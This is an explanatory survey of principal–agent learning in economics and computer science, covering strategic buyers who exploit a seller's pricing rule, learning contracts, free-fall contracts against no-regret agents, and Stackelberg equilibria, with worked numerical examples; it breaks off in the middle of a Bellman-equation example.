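# How a principal can learn from agents who understand its learning process: incentives and equilibria

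## What does it mean for an agent to model how a principal learns?

In a principal–agent relation, one party, the principal, sets terms and another, the agent, acts under them. For example, an employer sets pay and a worker decides how hard to work, or a tax authority sets audit rules and a taxpayer decides what to declare. *The Economic Theory of Agency* (Ross, 1973) defined the relation more narrowly, as one party acting for or on behalf of another. Later work uses the two words whenever one party sets terms and the other then responds, so a seller who posts a price is a principal and a customer who decides whether to buy at that price is an agent.

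The principal usually doesn't know some fact about the agent that would help it set better terms. If the two deal with each other repeatedly, the principal can try to infer that fact from the agent's behaviour and adjust pay, prices or rules in response. An agent who understands this has a reason to behave differently from the start, because its behaviour affects the terms it will get later. Economists and computer scientists study the games that result.

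### What the principal does not know

Sometimes the principal doesn't know what the agent does. In the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the background paper to that year's economics prize, a company's main shareholder sees the profit and the share price but not the manager's decisions that produced them. Economists call such decisions hidden actions. Hidden actions create moral hazard, which means the manager may choose what is good for the manager but bad for the two of them together.

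In other cases the principal does not know the agent's type, meaning the agent's private knowledge about itself, such as its costs or how much it values a good. The agent's actions and type can both be hidden. In an example from *Contracts with Private Cost per Unit-of-Effort* (2021), a brand hires a social media influencer without being able to see how much effort the influencer puts in or knowing what each unit of effort costs the influencer.

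A principal who cannot see the agent's action has to pay for results, so a contract in this theory lists a payment for each possible outcome. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives a small example. The agent can idle at no cost, make a moderate effort at a cost of 1, or make a high effort at a cost of 2. Idling always produces an outcome worth 0 to the principal. Moderate effort produces an outcome worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. High effort produces the outcome worth 7 with probability 5/6 and the outcome worth 1 with probability 1/6.

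Suppose the contract pays 0, 1 and 3 for the three outcomes. Moderate effort then earns the agent 2 on average, or 1 after its cost, while high effort earns 8/3, or 2/3 after its cost. Moderate effort is the agent's best response, meaning the action that gives it the highest expected payoff under the contract. The principal receives 4 on average, pays 2 and keeps 2. If the contract instead pays 3 for the best outcome and nothing for the others, both levels of effort leave the agent with 1/2 on average after costs. An indifferent agent is usually assumed to do what the principal prefers, since a tiny bonus would be enough to make it do so. The agent therefore chooses high effort and the principal keeps 3.5 on average, the most that any contract can yield here. A principal who sees the outcome worth 1 still cannot be sure what the agent did, because both levels of effort can produce it, although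 moderate effort is three times as likely to.

All of this assumes that the principal commits, meaning that it makes a binding choice before play and the other side knows about it, as when a tax authority publishes its audit rule and then applies it. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one side commits to the choice that serves it best given how the other will respond, and the other then plays its best response. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* that a principal can earn more this way than if both sides moved at once. But it has to know the agent's payoffs to find the right commitment.

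### From one meeting to many

A principal who does not know those payoffs can try to learn them over many rounds. It needs a learning rule, a procedure that turns past observations into the next action. In the model of Haghtalab and colleagues the principal commits to its rule before the first round, and each round then runs as follows:

1. The rule takes the record of all earlier rounds and returns this round's terms.
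2. The agent sees the terms and acts.
3. Both sides collect their payoffs, and the principal observes what the agent did. (With a hidden action, it observes only the outcome.)
4. The round joins the record.

The agent's action in the second step earns it a payoff now and also becomes part of the record the principal will use to set later terms. *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* (Zuo, 2026) illustrates this with a seller who posts prices. Once the seller has announced its rule, the interaction is a tree with a price at each fork, where the buyer either accepts or refuses. The buyer picks the path with the highest total payoff, choosing among 1,024 paths if there are ten rounds.

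Much of the research on learning contracts leaves out the second effect. In the standard model that Dütting and colleagues describe, the agent's type is drawn at random each round and the agent simply plays its best response, so the record is an accurate sample of how agents react. *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2021) explains that this is reasonable for an auction site such as eBay, where many buyers each turn up once or a few times, but not for online advertising, where a handful of intermediaries bid for many companies and meet the same seller billions of times a day. Those intermediaries have plenty of time to profit from a record that misrepresents them.

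An agent's discount factor, γ (gamma), is the weight it puts on a payoff one round later. With γ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth 0.9 now. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), expresses this weight as a number of rounds, in this case ten. An agent who cares equally about every round but expects to remain in the game with probability γ each time will make the same choices as one who discounts by γ. Sellers are often more patient than buyers. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) gives the example of an advertiser who wants to reach people who have just looked at its product online. The chance to show them an advertisement loses value fast, while the website selling the space can wait for its money.

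The usual measure of a learning rule is regret, the gap between its total payoff and that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. If a stall sells one cup of coffee a day at 4 for ten days, and each customer would have paid 5, its regret is 10.

### Three kinds of agent

Results about learning principals depend heavily on what sort of agent sits on the other side. Three sorts recur in the literature.

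| Agent | What it knows | What it optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Its type and this round's terms | Its payoff in this round |
| Regret-minimising | Its past actions and the payoffs they brought | Its total payoff, judged against the best fixed action in hindsight |
| Forward-looking | Its type, and the principal's learning rule or a forecast of it | The discounted sum of its payoffs over all rounds |

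The myopic agent in the contract example above does not plan ahead, but to work out a best response it must know how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, note that real behaviour often falls short of this, and they replace the best response with learning. Their agent does not know the principal's current strategy and chooses based on past rounds. They require only that its average regret end up small, which many common algorithms achieve. One simple version, the mean-based learner in *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025), responds to how often the principal has taken each action so far.

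An agent may have good reason to minimise regret without modelling how the principal will react. In *Robust Learning with Private Information* (2025), the agent cannot tell whether the principal's behaviour is fixed or adapts to its own, so it gives an algorithm its type and the number of rounds and follows the algorithm's instructions. A regret-minimising agent learns from the past but has no model of the principal's reactions, and in that respect it resembles the myopic agent more than the forward-looking one.

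The forward-looking agent has a model of how the principal learns, but authors mean different things by that. Amin and colleagues assume the most. In their setting, the seller announces its pricing algorithm, and the buyer studies it before the first round. Haghtalab and colleagues do the same, as does Zuo. The agent can then calculate which terms will follow from any sequence of its own choices.

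An agent that doesn't know the principal's learning rule can still try to predict how the principal will update. *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong) separates adaptive players, who respond only to their own experience, from sophisticated ones. In *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information* (Chong, Camerer and Ho), sophisticated players anticipate how their opponents will adjust and "teach" them, choosing actions now for the responses they will bring later. Players can do this even if their opponents have announced nothing. Their predictions can be wrong, so a cautious agent will discount what it expects to gain.

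The weakest case is an agent who receives a summary of what the principal has learned. In *A brief note on learning problem with global perspectives* (Befekadu, 2026), the principal sends each agent a weighted average of all the agents' estimates, which is the "global perspective" of the title. These agents fit statistical models to data and have no incentive to mislead anyone. An agent with such an incentive would learn the principal's current estimates from the summary, but not how its own next action would change them, which it would need to know to manipulate them.

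### A buyer who refuses a good price

Suppose a buyer values a good at 0.80 in every round, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the seller does not know this. The seller opens at 0.75. If the buyer accepts, the seller concludes that the good is worth at least that much to the buyer and keeps that price in all later rounds. If the buyer refuses, the seller concludes that the price was too high and lowers it to 0.50 in all later rounds. This rule is similar to one that Amin and colleagues analyse, in which the price starts at 1 and falls by a fixed proportion after every refusal, but here the price can fall only once.

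Accepting gives the buyer 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05 in each round. Refusing gives it nothing now and 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 in each round afterwards. If the game has no fixed end, the discounted totals are:

- accept: 0.05 + 0.05γ + 0.05γ² + … = 0.05/(1 − γ)
- refuse: 0 + 0.30γ + 0.30γ² + … = 0.30γ/(1 − γ)

Refusing is better when 0.30γ exceeds 0.05, that is, when γ is greater than 1/6. This requires very little patience, since a discount factor of 1/6 corresponds to an effective horizon of 1.2 rounds. If the game lasts only two rounds, the threshold rises only to 1/5. A buyer with γ = 0.9 gets 2.70 by refusing and 0.50 by accepting.

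A myopic buyer always accepts, because 0.05 is better than nothing. A regret-minimising buyer has no past payoffs to go on in the first round, so it might accept or refuse. If it refuses, it gets the lower price without having aimed for it.

The buyer's incentive to refuse also depends on how sure it is of the rule. If it believes that a refusal will lower the price with probability q, and that the price will otherwise stay at 0.75, it gains by refusing now when γ exceeds 1/(1 + 5q). When q is 1/2, the threshold is 2/7, which is still low. When q is 1/10, the threshold rises to 2/3, and a moderately impatient buyer will accept the gain of 0.05 now.

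The seller loses information as well as a sale. Its rule treats a refusal as evidence of a low value, which is correct for a myopic buyer. But a buyer who values the good at 1, the top of the scale, gets 0.25 a round by accepting and 0.50 a round from the next round on by refusing, so it refuses whenever γ is above 1/2. Buyers with lower values have even less to lose by waiting. When γ is above 1/2, every buyer who knows the rule therefore refuses 0.75, and the seller can learn nothing about their values from the refusal.

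Ordinary regret does not capture the problem. Over 100 rounds the seller collects 0.50 ninety-nine times, for a total of 49.50. Judging by the recorded responses, the buyer pays at most 0.50, so the best fixed price would have earned 50 and the seller's regret is only 0.50. If the buyer had accepted every price up to its value, the seller could have charged 0.80 each round and earned 80. Amin and colleagues proposed strategic regret, which measures the shortfall against what that truthful buyer would have paid, here 30.50. Haghtalab and colleagues also call it Stackelberg regret, and define it for games in general as the shortfall against the best fixed commitment facing an agent that best-responds each round.

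The seller in this example reacts at once and completely. This leaves open whether a slower reaction would have kept the buyer honest, and how much revenue a patient buyer can take from even the best rule. It is also unclear what counts as an equilibrium when the buyer chooses its behaviour knowing the seller's rule and the seller should have foreseen that choice. The example also depends on the seller changing its price for good. A seller who understood the refusal would want to go back to 0.75 in the third round, and a buyer who expected that would have much less reason to refuse. We therefore also need to ask what happens if the seller cannot commit to its rule.

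It also matters whether the seller suspects that buyers are modeling it. *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (2026) studies an agent who chooses which of its possible actions to reveal to a principal that unknowingly designs its contract on a mistaken belief. If the principal knows the belief is mistaken, it may start to model the agent in turn, and then it is no longer obvious which of them is leading. A seller with many buyers might check one buyer's refusals against another's purchases, but this may fail if the buyers anticipate it. All of these calculations assume that a buyer will give up a sure gain of 0.05 today for the sake of a price it has not yet seen, which real buyers may not do.

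## What happens when the agent does not look ahead?

The price-cutting seller would have done well against a myopic buyer, because each answer would have narrowed down what the buyer would pay. Agents who don't look ahead are the baseline for judging later results. A principal can learn a myopic agent's payoffs quickly and with little loss, but an agent that instead learns from its own past payoffs may keep working long after the principal stops paying.

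### Finding the smallest payment

*Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games* (Scheid, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2024) studies a principal who can see which action the agent takes and pay for it directly. The agent knows its payoff from each action, a number between 0 and 1. The principal gets a random reward that depends on the agent's action, but knows neither the agent's payoffs nor its own average rewards. Each round, the principal offers a payment for one action, and the agent takes whichever action then gives it the most.

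For example, suppose three tasks give a worker 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and give the principal 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8 on average. Without payment, the worker does the first task. To make up for what the worker loses by switching, the principal must pay 0.3 for the second task or 0.7 for the third. After paying, the principal keeps 0.1, 0.4 or 0.1 from the three tasks, so it should pay for the second, even though the third is worth more to it before payment. The principal's best choice also has the highest joint payoff, 1.3 against 1.0 for either of the others, because the principal has to pay exactly what the worker gives up.

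The principal doesn't know any of these numbers at the start. Scheid and colleagues have it proceed as follows:

1. It searches for the smallest payment for each action by halving. For the second task it offers 0.5, which the worker accepts, then 0.25, which the worker refuses, then 0.375 (accepted), 0.3125 (accepted) and 0.28125 (refused). After five offers it knows that the payment lies between 0.28125 and 0.3125. In a game of T rounds it makes about log₂ T offers for each action, which narrows the range to 1/T.
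2. It adds 1/T to the upper end of the range so that the agent is never indifferent. The result is at most 2/T too high, so the principal overpays by no more than 2 over the whole game.
3. It spends the remaining rounds learning which action to buy, using a bandit algorithm. This is a standard method for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards, by trying them all and moving towards those that do well. The principal feeds the algorithm its reward minus the payment.

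With three tasks and 1,000 rounds, the search takes 30 rounds. With K actions, T rounds and a common bandit algorithm, the principal's total regret grows no faster than √(KT log T), apart from a smaller term for the search. Even a principal who could choose the actions directly would face regret of order √(KT) in the worst case, so working through the agent adds very little regret. Scheid and colleagues get a similar result when the available actions change from round to round, if both sides' rewards are linear in each action's features.

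The search relies on every answer being correct. If the worker refuses the first offer of 0.5 and answers truthfully from then on, the principal searches only between 0.5 and 1 and settles on about 0.5. The worker then gets 0.2 more than necessary every time it does the task. A myopic agent has no reason to do this on purpose, but could do so by mistake if it were unsure of its own payoffs.

### When the agent is still learning its own payoffs

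Liu and Ratliff (2025) study such an agent in *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents*. Their example is online shopping, where customers rarely know how much they will like each of many products. The agent is still myopic. It keeps an average of its past rewards from each action and takes the action with the highest average plus payment.

The smallest payment now changes during the game. If the worker's average for the second task rises from 0.6 to 0.7 after a good day, the payment needed for it falls from 0.3 to 0.2. If the first task goes badly, the payment needed for every other task falls. A payment that worked yesterday may therefore fail today, and the principal's offers influence which averages change.

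Liu and Ratliff combine a new search method with elimination, in which the principal gradually drops the actions that look worst. Unlike most elimination algorithms, which drop an action for good, theirs returns to bad actions in some rounds. This makes later searches easier, because the payment for any one action also depends on the agent's estimates of the others. The principal's regret is of order √(KT log T), as it was with an agent who knew its payoffs. Regret here is the shortfall against a principal who knows the agent's current estimates and offers the best payment for them in every round.

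The agent may also explore. In round t, it can ignore its estimates and take any action with a probability of at most a constant times √(log(2t)/t). If the constant is 1, this limit is 23% in round 100 and 3% in round 10,000. The principal can then learn little from a single refusal, so it repeats the whole search several times, tests the payments it has found and uses medians to decide which actions to keep. Its regret rises to the order of K^(1/3)T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms.

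An earlier method by Dogan and colleagues, for an agent who explores but otherwise knows its payoffs, had regret of order T^(11/12). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 316,000, so the principal is hardly learning at all. Liu and Ratliff's bound is 10,000 for their harder problem and about 1,000 for the agent in the earlier work. But the principal needs to know the limit on exploration in advance, and an agent who exceeded it could make the search fail.

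### A contract that stops paying

If the agent's action is hidden, the principal can pay only for results. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) studies agents who, like a new team member or an intern, have to learn from experience how much effort is worthwhile. They follow a learning algorithm that keeps their regret low. If the principal offers the best single-round contract every time, such an agent soon behaves much like one that best-responds, and the principal earns about the same from either. Guruganesh and colleagues ask whether a principal who knows how the agent learns can do better by changing the contract over time.

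What happens depends on the algorithm. A mean-based algorithm tracks the total that each action would have earned over all rounds so far. If one action's total trails another's by more than a small fraction of T, the algorithm plays the trailing action with only a small probability. Both the fraction and the probability shrink towards zero as T grows. Several of the best-known learning algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which shifts probability towards actions in proportion to their past success.

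In the main example, success is worth 1 to the principal and failure is worth 0. The agent can idle at no cost and never succeed, make a moderate effort at a cost of 1/6 and succeed half the time, or make a high effort at a cost of 1/2 and always succeed. A contract is a payment for success. The agent is indifferent between idling and moderate effort at a payment of 1/3, and between moderate and high effort at 2/3. The first payment earns the principal (1 − 1/3) × 1/2 = 1/3 a round and the second earns it (1 − 2/3) × 1 = 1/3, which is the most any fixed contract can earn.

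Now suppose the game lasts 1,200 rounds. The principal pays slightly more than 2/3 for success in the first 600 rounds and nothing in the last 600. In the first half, the agent chooses high effort and earns about 1/6 a round, while the principal earns about 1/3. When the payments stop, high and moderate effort both have running totals of about 100, with high effort a little ahead. Each unpaid round then reduces the total for high effort by 1/2 but the total for moderate effort by only 1/6.

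| After round | High effort | Moderate effort | Idling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 900 | −50 | 50 | 0 |
| 1,200 | −200 | 0 | 0 |

Moderate effort leads almost at once and stays ahead of idling until the last round. The agent therefore works without pay for 600 rounds, succeeding half the time. The principal collects 200 in the first half and 300 in the second, for a total of 500, or 5/12 a round. The best fixed contract would have earned it 400.

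Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract, because the agent's effort falls level by level once the pay stops. If the principal stops paying before the halfway point, the agent's accumulated payoff from moderate effort runs out early, and the agent idles for the rest of the game. If the principal stops later, it pays for effort that it could have had for free.

The agent earns 100 in the first half and loses it all in the second. A fixed payment of 2/3 would have left it with 200, while a fixed payment of 1/3 would also have left it with nothing. A myopic agent who saw the current contract would have stopped working in round 601 and kept its 100. The principal can exploit the learning agent because it responds to the average of past contracts, which stays high long after the current one has become worthless.

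The agent has no regret in the ordinary sense, because no fixed action would have earned more than it did. Idling or moderate effort throughout would have earned 0, and high effort throughout would have lost 200. But the agent does have swap regret, which compares its total with what it would have earned by replacing every use of each action with the best single substitute for that action. The agent made a moderate effort in the 600 unpaid rounds, at a total cost of 100. Idling in just those rounds would have saved all of it, so the agent's swap regret is 100.

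When the only outcomes are success and failure, no payment schedule earns the principal more against a mean-based agent than the best free-fall contract. The proof takes any schedule and simplifies it without lowering the principal's payoff. Because the agent responds to the average payment so far, the principal can make the payment constant over any stretch in which the agent keeps to one action. Where the agent is indifferent, a tiny increase in pay makes it choose the higher effort. After these changes the agent's effort never rises, and keeping pay up for longer before cutting it to zero is at least as good for the principal as lowering it gradually.

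With more than two outcomes, this still holds if the principal only scales a single contract up or down. If the principal can change the payment for each outcome separately, it can sometimes do better. In one example with four actions, Guruganesh and colleagues found a schedule worth at least 0.764 a round, while the best free-fall contract is worth at most 0.753. They left open whether any algorithm can compute the best schedule in general.

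Free-fall contracts don't always hurt the agent. Guruganesh and colleagues construct cases with n levels of effort that are all worth nearly the same to the principal under a fixed contract, although the higher levels produce far more in total. The principal then has little reason to pay for high effort unless it expects free work later. With a free-fall contract it does expect this, and the agent earns more in the paid phase than it loses afterwards. Both sides end up better off than under the best fixed contract, which matters when an agent chooses its own learning rule. In auctions, by contrast, earlier work described by Guruganesh and colleagues showed that a seller can take the entire value of the good from a mean-based buyer.

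The principal also has to know when the game will end. If it plans for 1,200 rounds and the game lasts 2,400, the agent idles for the second half, and the principal finishes with 500 instead of the 800 that a fixed contract would have earned. The principal earns extra profit by letting the average payment fall, but to get the agent working again it would have to raise that average, which is expensive.

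Suppose the principal knows only the earliest and latest dates on which the interaction could end, and wants to beat the best fixed contract by a fraction ε whenever it ends. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that this is impossible if the latest date is more than e^(c/ε) times the earliest, where c depends on the contract problem. In the example, c is 1/2, so a 10% lead is impossible if the latest date is more than about 150 times the earliest. This limit is loose, and in practice a lead of that size could become impossible at a much smaller ratio. If a free-fall contract beats the best fixed contract when the end date is known, some lead remains possible however wide the range of dates, but it may be tiny.

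### How far low regret protects each side

An agent with low swap regret would have stopped working soon after the payments stopped. Guruganesh and colleagues note that against such an agent, no contract that changes over time does noticeably better than the best fixed contract. Similar limits hold in many other games, including those where the principal decides what information to reveal, as long as the agent has no private information.

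Let U* be the principal's payoff per round when it commits to its best strategy and the agent best-responds, and let δ be the agent's average regret per round. Two bounds then apply, under mild technical conditions:

- If the agent has average regret δ, the principal can secure at least U* minus an amount proportional to √δ. It only needs to play one fixed strategy.
- If the agent has average swap regret δ, the principal cannot get more than U* plus an amount proportional to δ. This is true even if it knows the agent's algorithm and moves after seeing how likely the agent is to take each action.

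If the principal sends a signal before the agent acts, the agent must have low regret for each signal separately. With good algorithms, both kinds of average regret fall roughly as 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. After 10,000 rounds that is 0.01, so, ignoring constants, the principal is guaranteed at least U* − 0.1 and cannot get more than U* + 0.01.

Both bounds come from reducing the long game to a single round with an agent that makes small mistakes. If the principal plays the same strategy throughout, the agent takes each action in some fraction of the T rounds. If the agent instead played a single round, using those fractions as probabilities, it would fall short of a best response by exactly its average regret, δ. The principal can therefore choose a strategy that tolerates mistakes of that size.

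The contract example shows where the square root comes from. If the principal pays 2/3 + m for success, where m is a small margin, the agent loses m/2 each round it makes a moderate effort instead of a high one. With average regret δ, it can do so in at most a fraction 2δ/m of the rounds. A larger margin costs the principal more in pay but allows fewer of these lapses. The best margin and the total loss are both proportional to √δ.

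The upper bound comes from grouping the rounds by the agent's action and averaging the principal's strategy within each group. Low swap regret means each action is nearly a best response to the average strategy in its group. The principal could therefore have produced almost the same result in a single round by picking a group at random and telling the agent which action to take. Since U* is the most the principal can earn in a single round, its average earnings per round over the long game cannot be much higher. The argument does not apply to the free-fall contract because the average payment in the rounds of moderate effort was zero, and moderate effort is a poor response to zero payment.

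The argument can break down when the agent has a private type. If the agent learns separately for each possible type, the same round may belong to one group for a low-cost type and to another for a high-cost type. To reproduce the result in a single round, the principal would have to tell each type only the action meant for it, which it can't do without knowing the type. If it announced the actions for all types, each type would learn more about the principal's strategy than its own record contains and might prefer a different action. Low swap regret for every type therefore doesn't keep the principal's payoff down to U*. This gap matters because a principal often wants to learn in order to discover the agent's type.

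### Learning without a shared prior

The payoff in a round may also depend on something that neither side knows when it acts. When an endowment hires a hedge fund, for example, the return depends on how markets move. Economists usually assume that both sides start with the same probabilities for such events (a common prior), which lets the principal work out how the agent will respond to any contract. But it is hard to say where these shared beliefs would come from in a complicated and changing world.

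Camara, Hartline and Johnsen (2020) proposed a way to do without them. *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (Collina, Roth and Shao, 2023) describes and extends this approach. The states of the world can follow any sequence, even one that an adversary picks. Each round, the principal forecasts the state, offers the terms that would be best if both sides believed the forecast, and recommends an action, which the agent is free to ignore. Both sides see the state at the end of the round.

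The principal's terms depend on past states and forecasts, not on the agent's past actions. An agent in this game therefore can't improve its later terms by acting differently now, even if it knows the principal's rule completely. The drawback is that the principal learns about the world but not about the agent, though in this model it already knows the agent's payoffs.

Collina and colleagues measure the result by policy regret, the principal's shortfall against the best fixed terms, counting how the agent would have responded to those terms. To keep this small they need two assumptions about the agent:

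- The agent has low swap regret among the rounds with any given combination of terms and recommendation, and would also have had it if the principal had offered fixed terms throughout.
- The agent has no secret information. Among the rounds with the same terms and recommendation, its actions look almost unrelated to the state, as far as either side's payoffs are concerned.

An agent who follows the recommendations satisfies both assumptions, and so does one who best-responds to a common prior. The second assumption is less obvious than the first but just as necessary. An agent who could foresee the state might use that knowledge to help the principal under one contract but not under another, and the principal would then regret not having offered the first contract. Collina and colleagues give a simple contract problem in which low swap regret alone isn't enough, whatever the principal does.

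The earlier design needed calibrated forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if, for instance, it rains on 30% of the days on which the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain. With many possible states there are too many forecasts to check, because their number grows at least as fast as 2 to the power of the number of states, which is over a million for 20 states. Collina and colleagues only require forecasts to be right on average over the rounds in which they lead to the same terms and the same recommended action. The regret bound then grows in proportion to the number of states rather than exponentially.

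The earlier design also assumed that any two actions nearly equal for the agent were nearly equal for the principal too. This often fails. At a payment of exactly 2/3 in the contract example, the agent is indifferent between high and moderate effort, but the principal gets 1/3 from one and 1/6 from the other. Collina and colleagues look instead for stable terms, under which every alternative to the agent's best response is either clearly worse for the agent or almost as good for the principal. In the example, paying slightly more than 2/3 is enough to make the terms stable. They show how to find good stable terms for contracts that pay a fixed share of the proceeds, and for persuasion when there are only two states. Some other games have no stable terms, so the old assumption is still needed there.

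### Payments when actions have lasting effects

In the models so far, the agent's action in one round doesn't change the options or payoffs in the next. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) drops this restriction. Each episode has several steps, and the agent's action at each step affects both sides' rewards and the situation they face next. Both sides learn as they go. The principal sees the situation and the action, and can attach a payment to each action.

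Helou's scheme resembles that of Scheid and colleagues. In the first phase, the principal searches for the smallest payment that gets the agent to take each action in each situation. This payment has to cover the difference in the agent's rewards over the rest of the episode, since an action with a high immediate reward may lead to lower rewards later. Because a learning agent takes time to respond, the principal keeps each offer fixed for a batch of episodes and counts how often the agent takes the action. In the second phase, the principal applies a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns good sequences of decisions by trial and error, to its own rewards minus the estimated payments.

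The scheme requires the agent's total regret over T episodes to grow no faster than T^κ, for some κ below 1, whatever payments the principal offers. The agent must also visit every situation often enough in each batch for the counts to be reliable. Under these conditions, the combined average payoff of the principal and agent approaches the best possible. This guarantee covers social welfare, in which payments cancel out, but not the principal's share of the total.

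Helou's definition of regret is flawed because it compares the agent with a policy that is optimal for the agent's own rewards, leaving out the principal's payments. An agent who ignored every payment and followed that policy would have no regret, and the principal would learn nothing from its search. The scheme makes sense only if the comparison policy takes the payments into account.

Helou also simulates an agent who can reach a goal by a fast route that pollutes heavily, a slow route that pollutes less, or a detour that removes pollution but costs the agent more. Without payments, the agent mostly takes the fast route. A constant subsidy for the detour reduces pollution and raises the joint payoff. The principal in the simulation doesn't have to search for the right subsidy, so the two-phase scheme remains untested.

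## Which equilibrium concepts apply once the agent knows the learning rule?

An agent who knows the principal's learning rule chooses a plan for the whole game. Its best plan depends on the rule and on whether the principal is committed to following it. The principal's best rule depends on the plan it expects the agent to choose. In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its choice. Researchers use several equilibrium concepts for such games, which differ in who commits and what each side knows.

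| Concept | Who commits | Who knows what | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Nobody | Both sides know the payoffs and correctly expect each other's strategy | Both sides move at once and have no private information |
| Strong Stackelberg equilibrium | The principal, to an action or to probabilities over its actions | The principal knows the agent's payoffs, and the agent sees the commitment | A single round, or terms that never change |
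| Equilibrium in policies | The principal, to a whole learning rule | The agent knows the rule and its own type; the principal knows at most how likely each type is | The rule is public and binding |
| Perfect Bayesian equilibrium | Nobody | The agent knows its type, and the principal forms beliefs about it | The principal can use what it learns however it likes |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium | Nobody | Neither side needs to know the other's payoffs or rule | Both sides minimise regret |

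### A game in which commitment pays

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) illustrates the value of commitment with a small game. The principal (leader) picks a row and the agent (follower) picks a column. Each cell lists the principal's payoff first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its own strategy while the other's stays the same. Here U earns the principal 1 more than D in either column. If both sides move at once, the principal therefore plays U, the agent expects this and plays L, and each gets 1. The principal would prefer D and R, where it gets 2, but it can't bring about that outcome just by announcing D. It would still gain 1 by playing U instead, so the agent would ignore the announcement and play L.

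If the principal can commit to D, the agent plays R and the principal gets 2. It can do better by committing to probabilities instead. Let p be the probability of U, and suppose the agent sees p but not the row that comes up. The agent expects p from L and 1 − p from R, so R is a best response as long as p is at most 1/2. The principal then gets 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, which is highest at p = 1/2, where it gets 2.5 and the agent gets 0.5. If p is 1/2 or more and the agent plays L, the principal gets p, which is at most 1.

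The same method works in larger games. For each possible response, the principal finds the best commitment that makes this response optimal for the agent, then keeps the best of these commitments. The agent must not see the row before responding. If the principal tossed a coin in public and committed to the result, it would get 1 after U and 2 after D, or 1.5 on average.

### What happens at a tie

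At p = 1/2 the agent is indifferent between L and R. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that it then does what the principal prefers. If u(x, y) is the principal's payoff and BR(x) is the set of the agent's best responses to a commitment x, the equilibrium is the pair that solves

maximise u(x, y) over all x and all y in BR(x).

If the agent breaks ties in the principal's favor, the principal's best commitment gives it at least as much as any Nash equilibrium, because it could always commit to its Nash strategy. A weak Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that the agent breaks ties against the principal. If the agent played L at p = 1/2, the principal would get 0.5 instead of 2.5.

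The principal can avoid the tie by choosing p = 0.49, which makes R strictly better for the agent and earns the principal 2.49. In almost all games, a small adjustment like this can bring the principal arbitrarily close to its payoff under favourable ties. But Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, prove that the best commitment itself is usually fragile if it mixes actions. When they draw both sides' payoffs at random from a continuous distribution, the best commitment is, with probability 1, either a single action to which the agent has only one best response, or a mix at which another best response would hurt the principal. As long as the agent's response stays the same, the principal's payoff is linear in the probabilities it commits to, so it keeps gaining by shifting them in one direction until the agent is about to switch.

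Even if the principal stays just short of the tie, a mistake that barely hurts the agent can hurt the principal much more. At p = 0.49, playing L by mistake lowers the agent's payoff by 0.02 and the principal's by 2. At p = 0.4, the principal earns 0.09 less, but the same mistake lowers the agent's payoff by 0.20, so the agent has a much stronger reason to avoid it.

### Committing to a learning rule

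A principal who doesn't know the agent's payoffs cannot work out that p should be 1/2, but it can commit to a learning rule. In the model of Haghtalab and colleagues, the agent then chooses a policy that determines its response from the history of play and the principal's current action. In an equilibrium in policies, the agent's policy is its best response to the whole rule, and no other rule would have earned the principal more, given how the agent would have responded to that rule.

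Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, call this "a Stackelberg equilibrium problem in algorithm space". Their principal knows how likely each type of agent is and chooses the learning rule with the highest expected payoff, again assuming that agents break ties in its favour. Without these probabilities, the concept may not single out a rule, since a rule that does well against one type can do badly against another. The principal then needs a different goal, such as maximising its payoff against the worst type. The best rule can also be hard to find. The paper gives a fast method for rules that must have low regret, but without that restriction its method slows down exponentially as both the game and the number of types grow. With several agents, the concept must also specify how they react to one another. In a non-responsive equilibrium,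 for example, no agent's plan depends on what the others did.

### The agent's control problem

Once the principal has fixed its rule, the agent no longer has to guess what the principal will do. It faces a control problem, a series of decisions in which each one changes the situation for the next. The state is the principal's memory m, which contains everything the rule keeps from the past. In state m the principal plays A(m) and the agent responds with y. The agent earns v(A(m), y), and the memory changes to f(m, y). If V(m) is the most the agent can earn from state m onwards, then

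V(m) = max over y of [ v(A(m), y) + γ V(f(m, y)) ].

This equation, called a Bellman equation, adds the agent's current payoff to the discounted value of the memory that its response leaves behind. A myopic agent considers only the current payoff. If the rule involves chance, the discounted value is averaged over the possible next states. If the game has a known end, V also depends on how many rounds remain.

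Suppose the principal in the two-by-two game looks for a high p at which the agent still plays R. It starts at 0.4 and keeps p unchanged after R. After L it lowers p, first to 0.2 and then to 0, where it stays. The memory is just the current value of p. For an agent with γ = 0.9, the equation gives:

- At p = 0, playing R earns 1 a round, so V(0) = 10.
- At p = 0.2, playing R for ever is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. Playing L once and then moving to p = 0 is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2, so V(0.2) = 9.2.
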